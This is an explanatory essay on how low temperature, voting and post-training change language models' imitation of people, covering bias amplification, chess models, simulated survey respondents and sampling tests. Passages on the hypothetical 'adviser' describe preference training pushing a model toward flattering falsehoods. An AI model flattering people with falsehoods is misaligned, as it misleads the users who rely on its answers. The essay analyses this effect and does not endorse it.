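A large slope can still produce a small change in percentage points. A slope of 2 raises a 60% share to 69%, but it raises a 97% share only to 99.9%, even though that nearly eliminates the exceptions. The overall figure for Qwen also combines changes in both directions, so an increase in women among the nurses could offset a decrease among the carpenters. Decoding barely changed how many women appeared overall, but it may still have strengthened stereotypes in particular jobs.

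### Why tests of temperature disagree

Most other tests of temperature on post-trained models find small effects. *FAIRGAMER* (2025), which studied social bias in video game characters run by language models, raised the temperature of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0 to 1 and improved the model's fairness score by about 5% at most. *SPAGBias* (2026) tested which gender models associate with different places. Temperature made little difference to most models and almost none to Phi3. The exception was a small DeepSeek chat model that sometimes gave "man" and "woman" nearly equal probabilities. At low temperatures, it chose the slightly more probable word much more often. This fits the explanation for Qwen, since low temperatures can increase a word's share of the answers most when the probabilities are nearly equal.

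Some tests find *less* bias at low temperatures. Pandey and Chhetri (2026), in *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to rate how far they agreed with stereotypes about Nepali society and with sentences that contradict them. The models preferred the stereotype in 36% of pairs at a temperature of 0 and in 43% at a temperature of 1. Sharpening should have this effect when the stereotype is a minority response. If a model usually rejects a stereotype, lower temperatures make it do so more consistently, much as greedy decoding removes the adviser's reckless answers.

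The same explanation may apply to *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which found that no single temperature gave the least bias for all four of its models. One of them, codechat-bison, showed the least bias at a temperature of 0.2, with a score of 19.36%. Average bias can easily vary like this if the biased answer is the most likely one on some questions but not on others.

When Pandey and Chhetri had the models complete the beginnings of stereotyped sentences, the share of stereotyped completions hardly changed with temperature. It was 74.5% at temperature 0, 75.5% at 0.3 and 74.0% at 1. However, they classified each completion by how many words it shared with a stereotyped sentence and with its opposite, a crude measure that might miss changes in meaning.

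*DIF* (2025), a test of implicit bias, found no clear pattern with temperature, only noise. It drew three answers to each question and used the most common one, which is also a form of sharpening. With two possible answers, one that the model gives 70% of the time wins such a vote 78% of the time. The voting therefore sharpened the answers at every temperature above zero and made results across temperatures more alike than single samples would have been.

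In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had nine models write out how likely a traveler was to choose each of 300 airports. The main findings held under greedy decoding, although the number of airports mentioned for Indianapolis trips fell from 32 to 27. Switching models made a much bigger difference. Two sizes of Llama agreed on the most popular destination for only 30% of the traveler profiles. Temperature in this setup affects how a model writes down its numbers, so we can't infer from the results how often it would pick each airport if asked to choose one.

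*LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested models on judicial decisions and found noticeably less bias at a temperature of 1 than at 0. But the bias was still significant at 1, where temperature doesn't sharpen the models' probabilities, so the remaining bias must come from those probabilities or from other decoding settings.

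## When does sharpening reduce human mistakes?

Sharpening can exaggerate human mistakes, but it can also remove them. In one experiment, it made models play chess better than anyone they had learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on written records of games from Lichess, a chess website. Three models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. They learned only to predict the next character in the record of a game, without seeing a board or a list of rules and without any reward for winning.

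Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most likely move, to 1.5. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither surpassed the players it was trained on. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 never surpassed them.

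### Low temperature as a vote

Zhang and colleagues use the word *transcendence* for any case where a model's average score beats that of its best demonstrator. They proved that a perfect imitator can't achieve this by sampling at a temperature of 1 if all its demonstrators contribute equally in every situation. Such an imitator learns the average of their probabilities. The expected score R, like expected harm, is linear in those probabilities, so with k demonstrators

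R(imitator) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k ≤ max(R₁, …, R_k).

The imitator does as well as a demonstrator picked at random, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

Always choosing the most likely output isn't linear, so this limit no longer applies. Suppose five people answer a question with four options, and one knows the answer while the others guess at random. The right option gets 1/5 of the probability from the person who knows and a quarter of the remaining 4/5 from the guessers, which makes 40%. Each wrong option gets 20%. An imitator that samples is right 40% of the time, but one that picks the most likely option is always right. If the five people take turns being the one who knows, each of them is also right only 40% of the time.

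Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this and describe low temperature as a majority vote among the demonstrators, though an option needs only a plurality to win. Sharpening can also improve on a single person who usually makes the best move but sometimes plays at random, because that person's most likely move is always the best one.

In chess, the benefit came mostly from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues analyzed 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its Stockfish-estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at an important moment. If different players blunder in different ways, choosing their most common move avoids most of the blunders. Low temperature may also have prevented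 some of the model's own errors, such as illegal moves, but that alone wouldn't have made it better than the players it was trained on.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model trained on players up to 1500 failed because stronger players' moves vary less. In positions that came up more than 100 times, moves varied most among players rated up to 1000 and least among those rated up to 1500. Random errors may roughly account for the gap between 1000-rated and 1500-rated players, but not for the gap between 1500 and 2000. However, stronger players' moves might also vary less because they agree on good ones. Both successful models also ended up near 1500, so a small network that isn't given the board position may be unable to play much better than that.

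### When people make the same mistake

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that a vote helps in this way only if the demonstrators' errors are uncorrelated. They call this kind of improvement *skill denoising*. In one experiment, they simulated 100 people who each knew a random 20% of the facts about a fictional world and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the remaining facts. A model trained on what these people wrote answered over 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding, but at a temperature of 1 it was right about as often as the people were. About 80 of the 100 people were wrong about any given fact, but their wrong answers differed, so the right answer was usually more common than any single wrong one.

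Real people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out. A model can still outperform them through *skill selection* if people write more about what they know. Suppose one writer is right 90% of the time about contracts and 30% about taxes, and another is the reverse. Each is right 60% of the time on an even mix of questions. If each of them writes 80% of the texts on their stronger subject, an imitator that samples is right

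0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

of the time on both subjects. It beats both writers without any sharpening, although it makes errors exactly as often as they appear in its training data.

The taxonomy also includes *skill generalization*, where a model combines facts that no single person knew together. This was harder, and a model that didn't write out its reasoning answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut.

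### Which answer wins

Whether sharpening removes a mistake depends on whether the right answer is more common than the most common wrong one. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) proved this for *majority voting*, where a system asks a model the same question many times and returns the most frequent answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof from the law of large numbers. As the number of votes grows, each answer's share approaches its probability, so the most likely answer eventually wins every time.

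Strong sharpening therefore removes a mistake that is less common than the right answer, but makes a more common mistake happen every time. In an example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict on a factual claim 34% of the time and one wrong verdict 56% of the time, so with enough votes it would always be wrong. On another claim it was right 67% of the time, so voting would eventually make it always right.

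Mild sharpening can help even where strong sharpening would be disastrous. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, a popular misconception 42% of the time, and each of 18 different slips 1% of the time:

| | Right answer | Misconception | All slips together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 47% | 52% | 1% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% | 0% |

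A temperature of 0.5 nearly eliminates the slips, and the right answer gains from this. Any further sharpening mostly helps the misconception.

The same thing can happen when sharpening applies to whole texts. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines a gap δ, which is the average log-probability of a model's correct responses minus that of its incorrect ones. If P is the share of correct responses and α is the sharpening exponent, then P changes at the rate

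dP/dα = P(1 − P) · δ.

More sharpening helps as long as the gap is positive. In the example, if we treat each answer as a whole text, the gap starts positive and reaches zero at an exponent of about 2 (a temperature of 0.5).

Accuracy can similarly rise and then fall across a set of questions, as Chen and colleagues found when they increased the number of votes from 2 to 1,000 on 500 fact-checking questions. A right answer with a big lead wins after a few votes, but a wrong answer with a small lead needs many. Suppose each question has only two options, and a model is right 85% of the time on half the questions and 40% on the rest. Its accuracy is 62.5% with one vote per question and 64.6% with three, but it falls to 50% with very many.

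With only a few votes, chance also affects the result. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy decoding with a vote over five samples in very small models solving mathematics problems. Across eight tests, the vote replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems, though it improved overall accuracy in seven of the eight. When the vote did harm, the winning answer usually had no more than two of the five votes.

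### The adviser's mixed questions

The adviser gives mostly sound answers to routine questions and mostly flattering falsehoods to touchy ones. Suppose 20% of his clients' questions are touchy. An imitator that samples gives a bad answer, either flattering or reckless, 40% of the time on routine questions and 70% of the time on touchy ones, so its overall rate is

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46%.

With greedy decoding, the rate falls to 20%, since only the touchy questions still get a bad answer, which is always the flattering falsehood. The result depends on the mix of questions:

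| Touchy questions | Flattering answers: sampling → greedy | All bad answers: sampling → greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% → 20% | 46% → 20% |
| 3/7 (43%) | 43% → 43% | 53% → 43% |
| 50% | 45% → 50% | 55% → 50% |
| 4/7 (57%) | 47% → 57% | 57% → 57% |
| 80% | 54% → 80% | 64% → 80% |

Greedy decoding makes flattery more common overall when touchy questions exceed 3/7 of the total, and it makes bad answers more common when touchy questions exceed 4/7. It looks like a clear improvement for a firm whose clients mostly ask routine questions. By the scores used earlier, it also slightly lowers the expected harm on touchy questions, from 0.22 to 0.20, because it eliminates reckless answers.

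But with greedy decoding, a client with a touchy question never gets a sound answer, however many times they ask. With sampling, a client who asked five times would get at least one sound answer 83% of the time.

These figures assume that the model can tell the two kinds of question apart. If it couldn't, and 20% of questions were touchy, it would learn to give every question a 54% chance of a sound answer, 36% of a flattering one and 10% of a reckless one. Greedy decoding would then give everyone a sound answer. So a model that is better at predicting when people flatter can flatter more often once a developer sharpens it.

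### Do errors scatter in practice?

Crowds of models can do well when their errors are partly independent. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites an experiment in which 12 language models forecast the answers to 31 questions. The median of their forecasts was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people.

A test on Colombian law was less encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with one right and three wrong options. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the right answer was nearly always among the models' answers but sometimes lost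 the vote.

The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was about 0.746. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, which is true if one already knows which model is best. But the fairest comparison with sampling is a model picked at random, and compared with that, voting reduced errors from about 25% to 16%. The vote was wrong on about 48 questions, and on all but 5 of these at least one model had the right answer. As with the adviser, voting reduced errors overall but made the remaining ones permanent.

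These voters were models, not people, and they may share errors because they were trained on similar texts. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair, since they depended on a document the models didn't have or on a court ruling issued after their training. So we can't use the experiment to estimate how often people share a misconception, but it does show what happens in a vote when the voters share one.

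Even modest correlations can make a crowd much less useful. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models that judged the quality of other models' outputs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. By the standard formula for averaging correlated measurements, ten such judges are worth

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent ones, which matches the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of them would be worth fewer than five.

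### Sharpening and reasoning

Sharpening suits mathematics problems because there are many ways to get one wrong. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) points out that a model can give the correct answer more probability than any single wrong answer and still usually sample a wrong answer. Training a model to directly produce sharpened answers raised its accuracy by up to 23.0 percentage points on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

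Karan and Du sharpened whole texts without any training. Their method repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and tends to keep versions that the model finds more likely. They used an exponent of 4 and compared the results with low temperature and with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, the accuracies were:

| | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
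|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Whole-text sharpening | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Whole-text sharpening nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and science and beat it on programming, but it generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary decoding. Low temperature alone provided about three quarters of the gain on MATH500. On AlpacaEval, where another language model judges answers to everyday requests, low temperature improved the scores of two models but lowered that of a third from 7.05 to 5.29.

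Existing methods only approximate whole-text sharpening, so Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the sharpened distribution more closely and tested whether it was a good target. Results varied by model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, improved on its low-temperature accuracy, from 75.4% to 78.4% on MATH500 and from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA. The weaker Phi-3.5-mini improved only from 41.7% to 43.6% on MATH500 and stayed about the same on GPQA. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers, because shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities.

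Talwar and colleagues conclude that faithful sharpening helps only when a model is already reasonably well suited to the task. They also drew many answers to each MATH500 problem and checked whether at least one was correct. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an exponent of 1.5 raised the chance of this when they drew enough answers, while stronger sharpening lowered it. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) notes that such a test shows only whether the model can still produce a correct solution, not how the probability is spread over the different answers, which is what a vote depends on.

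### Which human failings are in the minority?

Sharpening is most likely to remove accidental errors. Most nurses who mean to write 5 milligrams do write 5, so an imitator that always picks the most common action would too. The same goes for typing errors, arithmetic slips and most chess blunders. Sharpening doesn't remove errors that most people make, such as wrong answers to trick questions or moves into chess traps that catch most players at a given level.

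Sharpening has mixed effects when people differ in their judgments. A greedy imitator of many judges would give the most common sentence for each kind of crime, so a defendant's sentence would no longer depend on which judge they happened to get. But if most judges are too harsh on some group, the imitator would be too harsh on that group every time.

Sharpening is likely to worsen biases that push most people the same way. Most of the employees in the retirement plan example kept the default, so a greedy imitator would keep it every time.

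Sharpening can reduce or worsen weakness of will, depending on how often the person gives in to temptation. If a former smoker gives in on one evening in twenty, a greedy imitator, which always picks the most likely action, never smokes. But if someone who keeps putting off a medical appointment has a 10% chance of booking it on any given day, a greedy imitator never books it, while one that faithfully samples from the person's behavior takes ten days on average.

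The effect of sharpening is hardest to predict for choices that people defend but would give up on reflection. If an official always applies a harsh rule, sharpening a model of him alone won't remove it, because his record contains no better alternative to favor. In a model of all officials, sharpening removes his rule if most of the others are lenient and makes it universal if most of them are harsh. Nobody has measured how much of the gap between people's behavior and their values consists of minority mistakes, and a model's probabilities alone aren't enough to work it out.

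## Do language models that play people exaggerate group differences?

A user can choose whom a language model imitates by naming a group in the prompt. If the prompt describes a 45-year-old conservative woman from Texas, a faithful imitator would give each possible answer as often as such women do. Marketers and social scientists already use models this way because simulated respondents cost far less than real ones. In most tests so far, simulated conservatives and liberals disagree considerably more than real ones do.

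### Simulated answers to two surveys

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared simulated respondents with real ones from two surveys. It used 10 questions about American attitudes from the General Social Survey, answered by 14,704 people, and 16 questions about values from the World Values Survey, answered by 91,774 people in 63 countries. The study tested four models at a temperature of 1: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each model read a short profile of a real respondent, with details such as age, sex, education, and politics or country, and predicted that person's answer. It did this for about 100 respondents per question. In a second version of the test, the model gave a probability for every possible answer.

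To judge the language models' accuracy, Chen and colleagues compared them with much simpler methods. They built a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with similar demographics, and fitted standard statistical models such as logistic regression. On American attitudes, the lookup table was right 58.9% of the time and logistic regression 62.2%, and no language model beat either. On the World Values Survey, the lookup table was right 38.8% of the time, while the language models' single answers were right 17.0% to 24.9%.

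The next measurement was how much of the variation in answers goes with group membership:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups).

At 0, knowing someone's group tells you nothing about their answer, and at 1 it settles the answer completely. The most extreme results concerned political views:

| Share of variation that political views explain | Real people | Models |
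|---|---|---|
| Confidence in banks | about 1.5% | up to about 67% |
| Attitudes to gender roles | about 10% | 60% to 69% |

In the survey, the share of real Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across the seven political categories. The simulation makes confidence in banks look strongly partisan.

Most questions showed a much smaller effect. In runs without many unusable answers, the median increase in η² was about 3 to 10 percentage points on the American survey and 3 to 14 on the World Values Survey. Part of that increase may be due to sample size, because Chen and colleagues compared small simulated samples with the full human data. If 100 people fall into seven categories that have nothing to do with their answers, η² still averages about 6%, so chance can't explain a figure of 67%.

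The models typically made the gap between the highest and lowest groups two to four times as large, which matters to a company deciding whom to advertise to. On whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for people, the gap between education levels was less than 5 points among real people but 74 points among the people Sonnet simulated.

Larger models exaggerated group differences no less than smaller ones. When the models gave probabilities for the American survey, the median increase in η² was 10.4 points for Sonnet and 5.9 for the smaller Haiku. With single answers on the World Values Survey, it was 13.6 points for the large Llama and 3.0 for the small one. Yet the overall distribution of American answers was nearly right when the models gave probabilities, so a researcher who checked only the totals would have missed the exaggeration.

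### Less variety within groups, larger gaps between them

Other researchers complain that models *flatten* people, which sounds like the opposite problem. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models against seven surveys in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* and found that models given only a sparse profile compressed real variety into a few simplified types. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that simulated answers can come close to survey averages while varying less than human answers.

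The two complaints are compatible, because one concerns the spread within a group and the other the distance between groups. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured both for Democrats and Republicans. They gave three models the demographics, party and ideology of real survey respondents and compared the results with those people's answers. In this table, 1 means the same as in real people:

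| | Qwen3.8-27B (three surveys) | Gemma-4-26B (three surveys) | GPT-6.1-Sol (one survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between parties | 1.4 to 1.8 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Spread within parties | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.56 to 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 2.5 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 4.3 | 7.6 |

Small samples don't explain the exaggeration here. The simulated and human samples were the same size, and two samples of real people differed from each other by at most 20% on any of these measures.

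η² depends on the gap between groups relative to the spread within them, so the two distortions multiply. Suppose politics explains 10% of the variation among real people, so the variation between groups is one ninth of the variation within them. Doubling the gap quadruples the variation between groups, which raises η² to 31%. Halving the spread instead also gives 31%. Doing both makes the ratio 16 times as large, or 16 to 9, and raises η² to 64%, which is about what Chen and colleagues found for gender roles.

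The simulated people's opinions were also too consistent. Their views on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as those of real people. Many real Republicans disagree with their party about something, but the models produced too few who did.

### Inkblots and abstract art

Survey questions cover subjects on which groups have well-known positions. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, instead used eight pieces of abstract art and four inkblots, on which groups have no known positions. They asked 300 people to name three objects, three concepts and a feeling that each of several pictures brought to mind. For each of five pairs of groups, such as Republicans and Democrats or morning people and night people, a separate 300 people guessed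 what members of the two groups would say.

Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, did both tasks. For the first they got a prompt such as "You are a Republican". Zhao and colleagues then had a language model read each set of words and say which of the two groups it came from, where pure guessing would be right 50% of the time. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the accuracies were:

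| | Politics | Gender | Extrovert or introvert | City or country | Morning or night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People answering for themselves | 49% | 54% | 60% | 51% | 52% |
| People guessing about groups | 65% | 75% | 77% | 75% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini playing a group member | 51% | 51% | 77% | 56% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini guessing about groups | 90% | 85% | 99.9% | 95% | 97% |

People exaggerate group differences too. Republicans and Democrats saw much the same things in an inkblot, but people guessing their answers made the two groups noticeably different. Training text contains both what Republicans write and what other people write about them, and a request to predict a Republican's answer resembles the second kind of writing more. If the demonstrator is someone guessing about a group, we should measure amplification against the rate for people's guesses, in the second row. GPT-4o mini's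 answers were 41 points easier to classify by politics than people's own answers, but 25 points easier than people's guesses.

Copying people's stereotypes can explain part of the exaggeration, but probably not all of it. The models' guesses were easier to tell apart than people's guesses in all 20 comparisons, which covered two models, five pairs of groups and two judges. This was true even though the people had first read a false statement that research had found differences between the groups, which presumably encouraged them to invent some.

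There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. The models ran at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, so most of their guesses came from a sharpened distribution. The same two models that produced the guesses also served as the judges. A judge that associates Republicans with flags will do well on answers from a model with the same association, but badly on real differences it hasn't learned. An accuracy near 50% for people's own answers therefore doesn't prove that the groups saw the same things.

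Zhao and colleagues report that people's guesses stayed fairly close in meaning to what people had actually seen, while the models' guesses moved to a different meaning. They call this *stereotype hallucination* and argue that it is not exaggeration. If they are right, an amplification slope is the wrong measure for it, because sharpening can enlarge a small difference between two groups but can't create one between groups that answer alike.

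### Where the exaggeration might come from

Prompts usually contain little besides demographics. This explains why models predict individuals badly, but I don't think it can explain why they exaggerate the gaps between groups. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the example of two 67-year-old white women, one of whom eats 800 calories a day and the other 2,200. A model given only their profiles can't distinguish them. But a perfect imitator given only the profile would draw its answers from the whole range of what such women eat, so the simulated group would be as varied as the real one.

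A model can exaggerate group differences if it gives its best guess instead of sampling, like the classifier that called every healthcare worker a nurse. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another answer yes to a question. If the groups are the same size, membership explains 4% of the variation in answers. A model that knows both percentages and guesses the likelier answer for each person will say yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second, so membership will explain 100% of the variation in its answers. Chen and colleagues' main prompt asked the model to predict how "this specific person" would answer, which encourages it to give its best guess, and sampling at a temperature of 1 doesn't undo that.

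But best guesses don't fully explain the exaggeration either. Sonnet exaggerated about as much when it gave probabilities for every answer as when it gave one answer. Bang and colleagues read the probabilities of Qwen and Gemma directly and drew answers from them without sharpening, and the party gaps were still too large. So these models' probabilities already exaggerate group differences before any decoding setting is applied.

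Sharpening a model's answers adds to the exaggeration. Bang and colleagues first adjusted Qwen's answers so that each party's totals matched the real ones, which left the correlation between unrelated issues at 1.21 times the human level. They then sharpened each simulated person's answers until that person was about as consistent as a real one. The correlation rose to 1.66 times the human level because every member of a party was converging on the party's most common answers.

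Sharpening was worth trying because Qwen's simulated people switched sides too often. Real people who answered the same questions ten days apart switched 8.1% of the time. Versions of Qwen with the usual remedies for stereotyping, such as a higher temperature, an invented life story or an instruction to be diverse, switched 15% to 18% of the time. These remedies made groups look more varied mainly by making each person more random, whereas real variety comes mostly from lasting differences between people. Bang and colleagues got better results by giving each simulated person lasting traits, such as how closely they follow politics and where they disagree with their party. When the simulated people were 90% as consistent as real people, this method reduced the error in Qwen's correlations to 1.65 on one survey, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 for a second sample of real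 people.

Even with long prompts, simulated answers can vary less than real ones. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 Baltimore residents along with each person's answers to 258 earlier questions. They registered the model's predictions for 22 questions in the 2026 survey before it began, so the model can't have memorized that year's answers. The average variance of the simulated answers was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the real ones. Asked where they would prefer to live in three years, 75% of the simulated residents chose their current home, compared with 30% of the real ones. Some of the missing variety may come from the temperature, which was 0.3. For both city versus county residents and Black versus White residents, the model got the direction of the difference right on 86% of questions,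 but it was much worse at predicting which differences would be large.

I think the most plausible explanation for the remaining exaggeration is that people mention their identity when it matters. A post that begins "as a conservative" is rarely about something on which conservatives and liberals agree. In a survey, everyone states their politics whether or not it is relevant to the question. A model could therefore copy the posts perfectly and still exaggerate political differences compared with a survey, because the posts are unrepresentative. Captions distort comparisons for image generators in a similar way, since they mention gender mostly when it is unexpected. Nobody has tested this explanation properly, because none of these studies compared the simulated answers with the models' training text.

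*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. The researchers had 23 models write about 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, and the researchers looked at which other attributes the model added. A quarter of the associations that human raters considered harmful appeared in at least half of the models, and all 23 models tended to put non-binary characters in the arts. Larger models did no better. Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that these common associations come from shared training text and similar post-training, but since the models have both in common, comparing them can't show which is responsible. Chen and colleagues tested only chat assistants, so their results leave the same question open.

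### Training on what people actually chose

If the problem is that models learn from what people write about groups, training on people's own answers should help. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 70,000 examples of how a group had answered a survey question, covering 3,362 questions. The models were trained to predict the distribution of answers within each group, so a model that gave everyone in a group the same answer would be penalized. This reduced the distance between predicted and real answers by up to 46% compared with other methods, including on surveys and groups that weren't in the training data.

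That leaves more than half of the distance even in the best case. Bafna and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on earlier waves of the Baltimore survey. The trained versions were better at ranking questions by how much they would divide people (a correlation of 0.44 with the real ranking, up from 0.31), but their answers still varied too little. Xie and colleagues report only preliminary improvements from training on data about a particular subject.

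*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that was further trained on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Only the human choices counted toward the training loss. For people who were not in the training data, Centaur gave the choice they made a typical probability of about 64%, up from 56% before this training.

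Centaur also seemed to reproduce the differences *between* people. In one experiment, players repeatedly choose between two slot machines and must decide when to try the one they know less about. When Centaur played by itself, its scores varied about as much as people's (standard deviations of 2.89 and 2.90), and its average was 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people. In another experiment, some people plan ahead, some repeat whatever paid off last time, and some mix the two. Centaur's simulated players included all three types. Binz and colleagues didn't test whether groups such as men and women differed by the right amount, so these results are evidence only about variation between individuals.

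Critics have mostly attacked the idea that Centaur is a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a model of behavior without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that similar behavior doesn't show similar thinking. This objection hardly matters here, because an imitator only has to behave like its demonstrator.

Centaur may predict people's choices from superficial patterns in their earlier ones. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four experiments with an instruction to always press J. Centaur still predicted the original human choices better than specialized psychological models did, though not as well as it had with the real instructions. An outside commentator in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* points out that four experiments aren't enough to refute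 the broader approach.

A model that relies on a person's earlier choices may go wrong when it has only its own. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a program that repeats the last choice. It predicts people quite well, since people often stick with an option, but when it plays by itself it may never switch. They also had Centaur play three games on its own at a temperature of 1. In one, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. Centaur switched only weakly to the other option, and in some runs it never switched, although in this game they compared it with a simple simulated learner instead of real people.

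In the slot machine game, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more turns left. This appears to conflict with the human-like exploration Binz and colleagues reported, and the disagreement is unresolved. The third game was a card-sorting test that wasn't in Centaur's training data, where players have to work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes. People sometimes keep using the old rule or lose track of the new one, and Centaur made both errors substantially more often, without any sharpening.

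## How much exaggeration comes from training after imitation?

Most of the language models that people use to simulate survey respondents have gone through post-training. Comparing them with their base versions shows what the later training adds. Developers usually train a model in four stages:

| Stage | What the model learns from | What training favors |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Huge amounts of text | Predicting the next token |
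| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Chosen examples of good answers | Predicting the next token of those answers |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, with a note of which one a rater preferred | Answers like the preferred ones |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards | Problems with answers that a program can check | Answers that pass the check |

Pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations are both imitation, with the same kind of loss but different demonstrators. Preference training and reinforcement learning optimize a score, which is a proxy that a model can over-optimize.

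Optimizing a reward changes a model differently from lowering its temperature. Developers often add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the model's earlier probabilities p. If r(y) is the reward for answer y, the best new probabilities q satisfy

log(q(a) / q(b)) = log(p(a) / p(b)) + (r(a) − r(b)) / β.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, aims for the same solution without a separate reward model. A reward adds to the log-odds between two answers, whereas temperature multiplies them, so a reward can make a less common answer overtake a more common one. Suppose raters like flattery enough that its reward exceeds that of the adviser's other answers by exactly β. The odds of flattery then rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Flattering falsehoods go from 30% to 54% of his answers to routine questions, where sharpening would have made them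 rarer, and from 60% to 80% on touchy ones.

### Sampling from a stated distribution

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested whether models can answer at random with probabilities given in the prompt. For example, a prompt might ask for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. They repeated each request 200 times at a temperature of 1 and calculated the total variation distance between the distribution of answers and the stated distribution.

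When GPT-4o was asked to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it answered A all 200 times. When the probabilities were swapped, it answered B all 200 times. It gave one answer so much probability that a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the highest available setting was 2. But when GPT-4o wrote out a whole distribution in one reply, it came within 0.05 of each of five targets.

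GPT-4o's base version isn't public, so Jang and colleagues compared smaller models with their base versions. These are the average distances over five targets:

| | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Post-training didn't make every result worse. On a 70–30 choice, the post-trained Llama came within 0.02 of the target, while its base version was off by 0.15.

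The developers of OLMo-2 released a copy of the model after each training stage. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after fine-tuning on demonstrations, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. Fine-tuning on demonstrations accounts for about 41% of the total rise, DPO for 44% and reinforcement learning for 15%. Each stage started from the model produced by the previous one, so we can't infer from these shares what DPO would have done to the base model directly.

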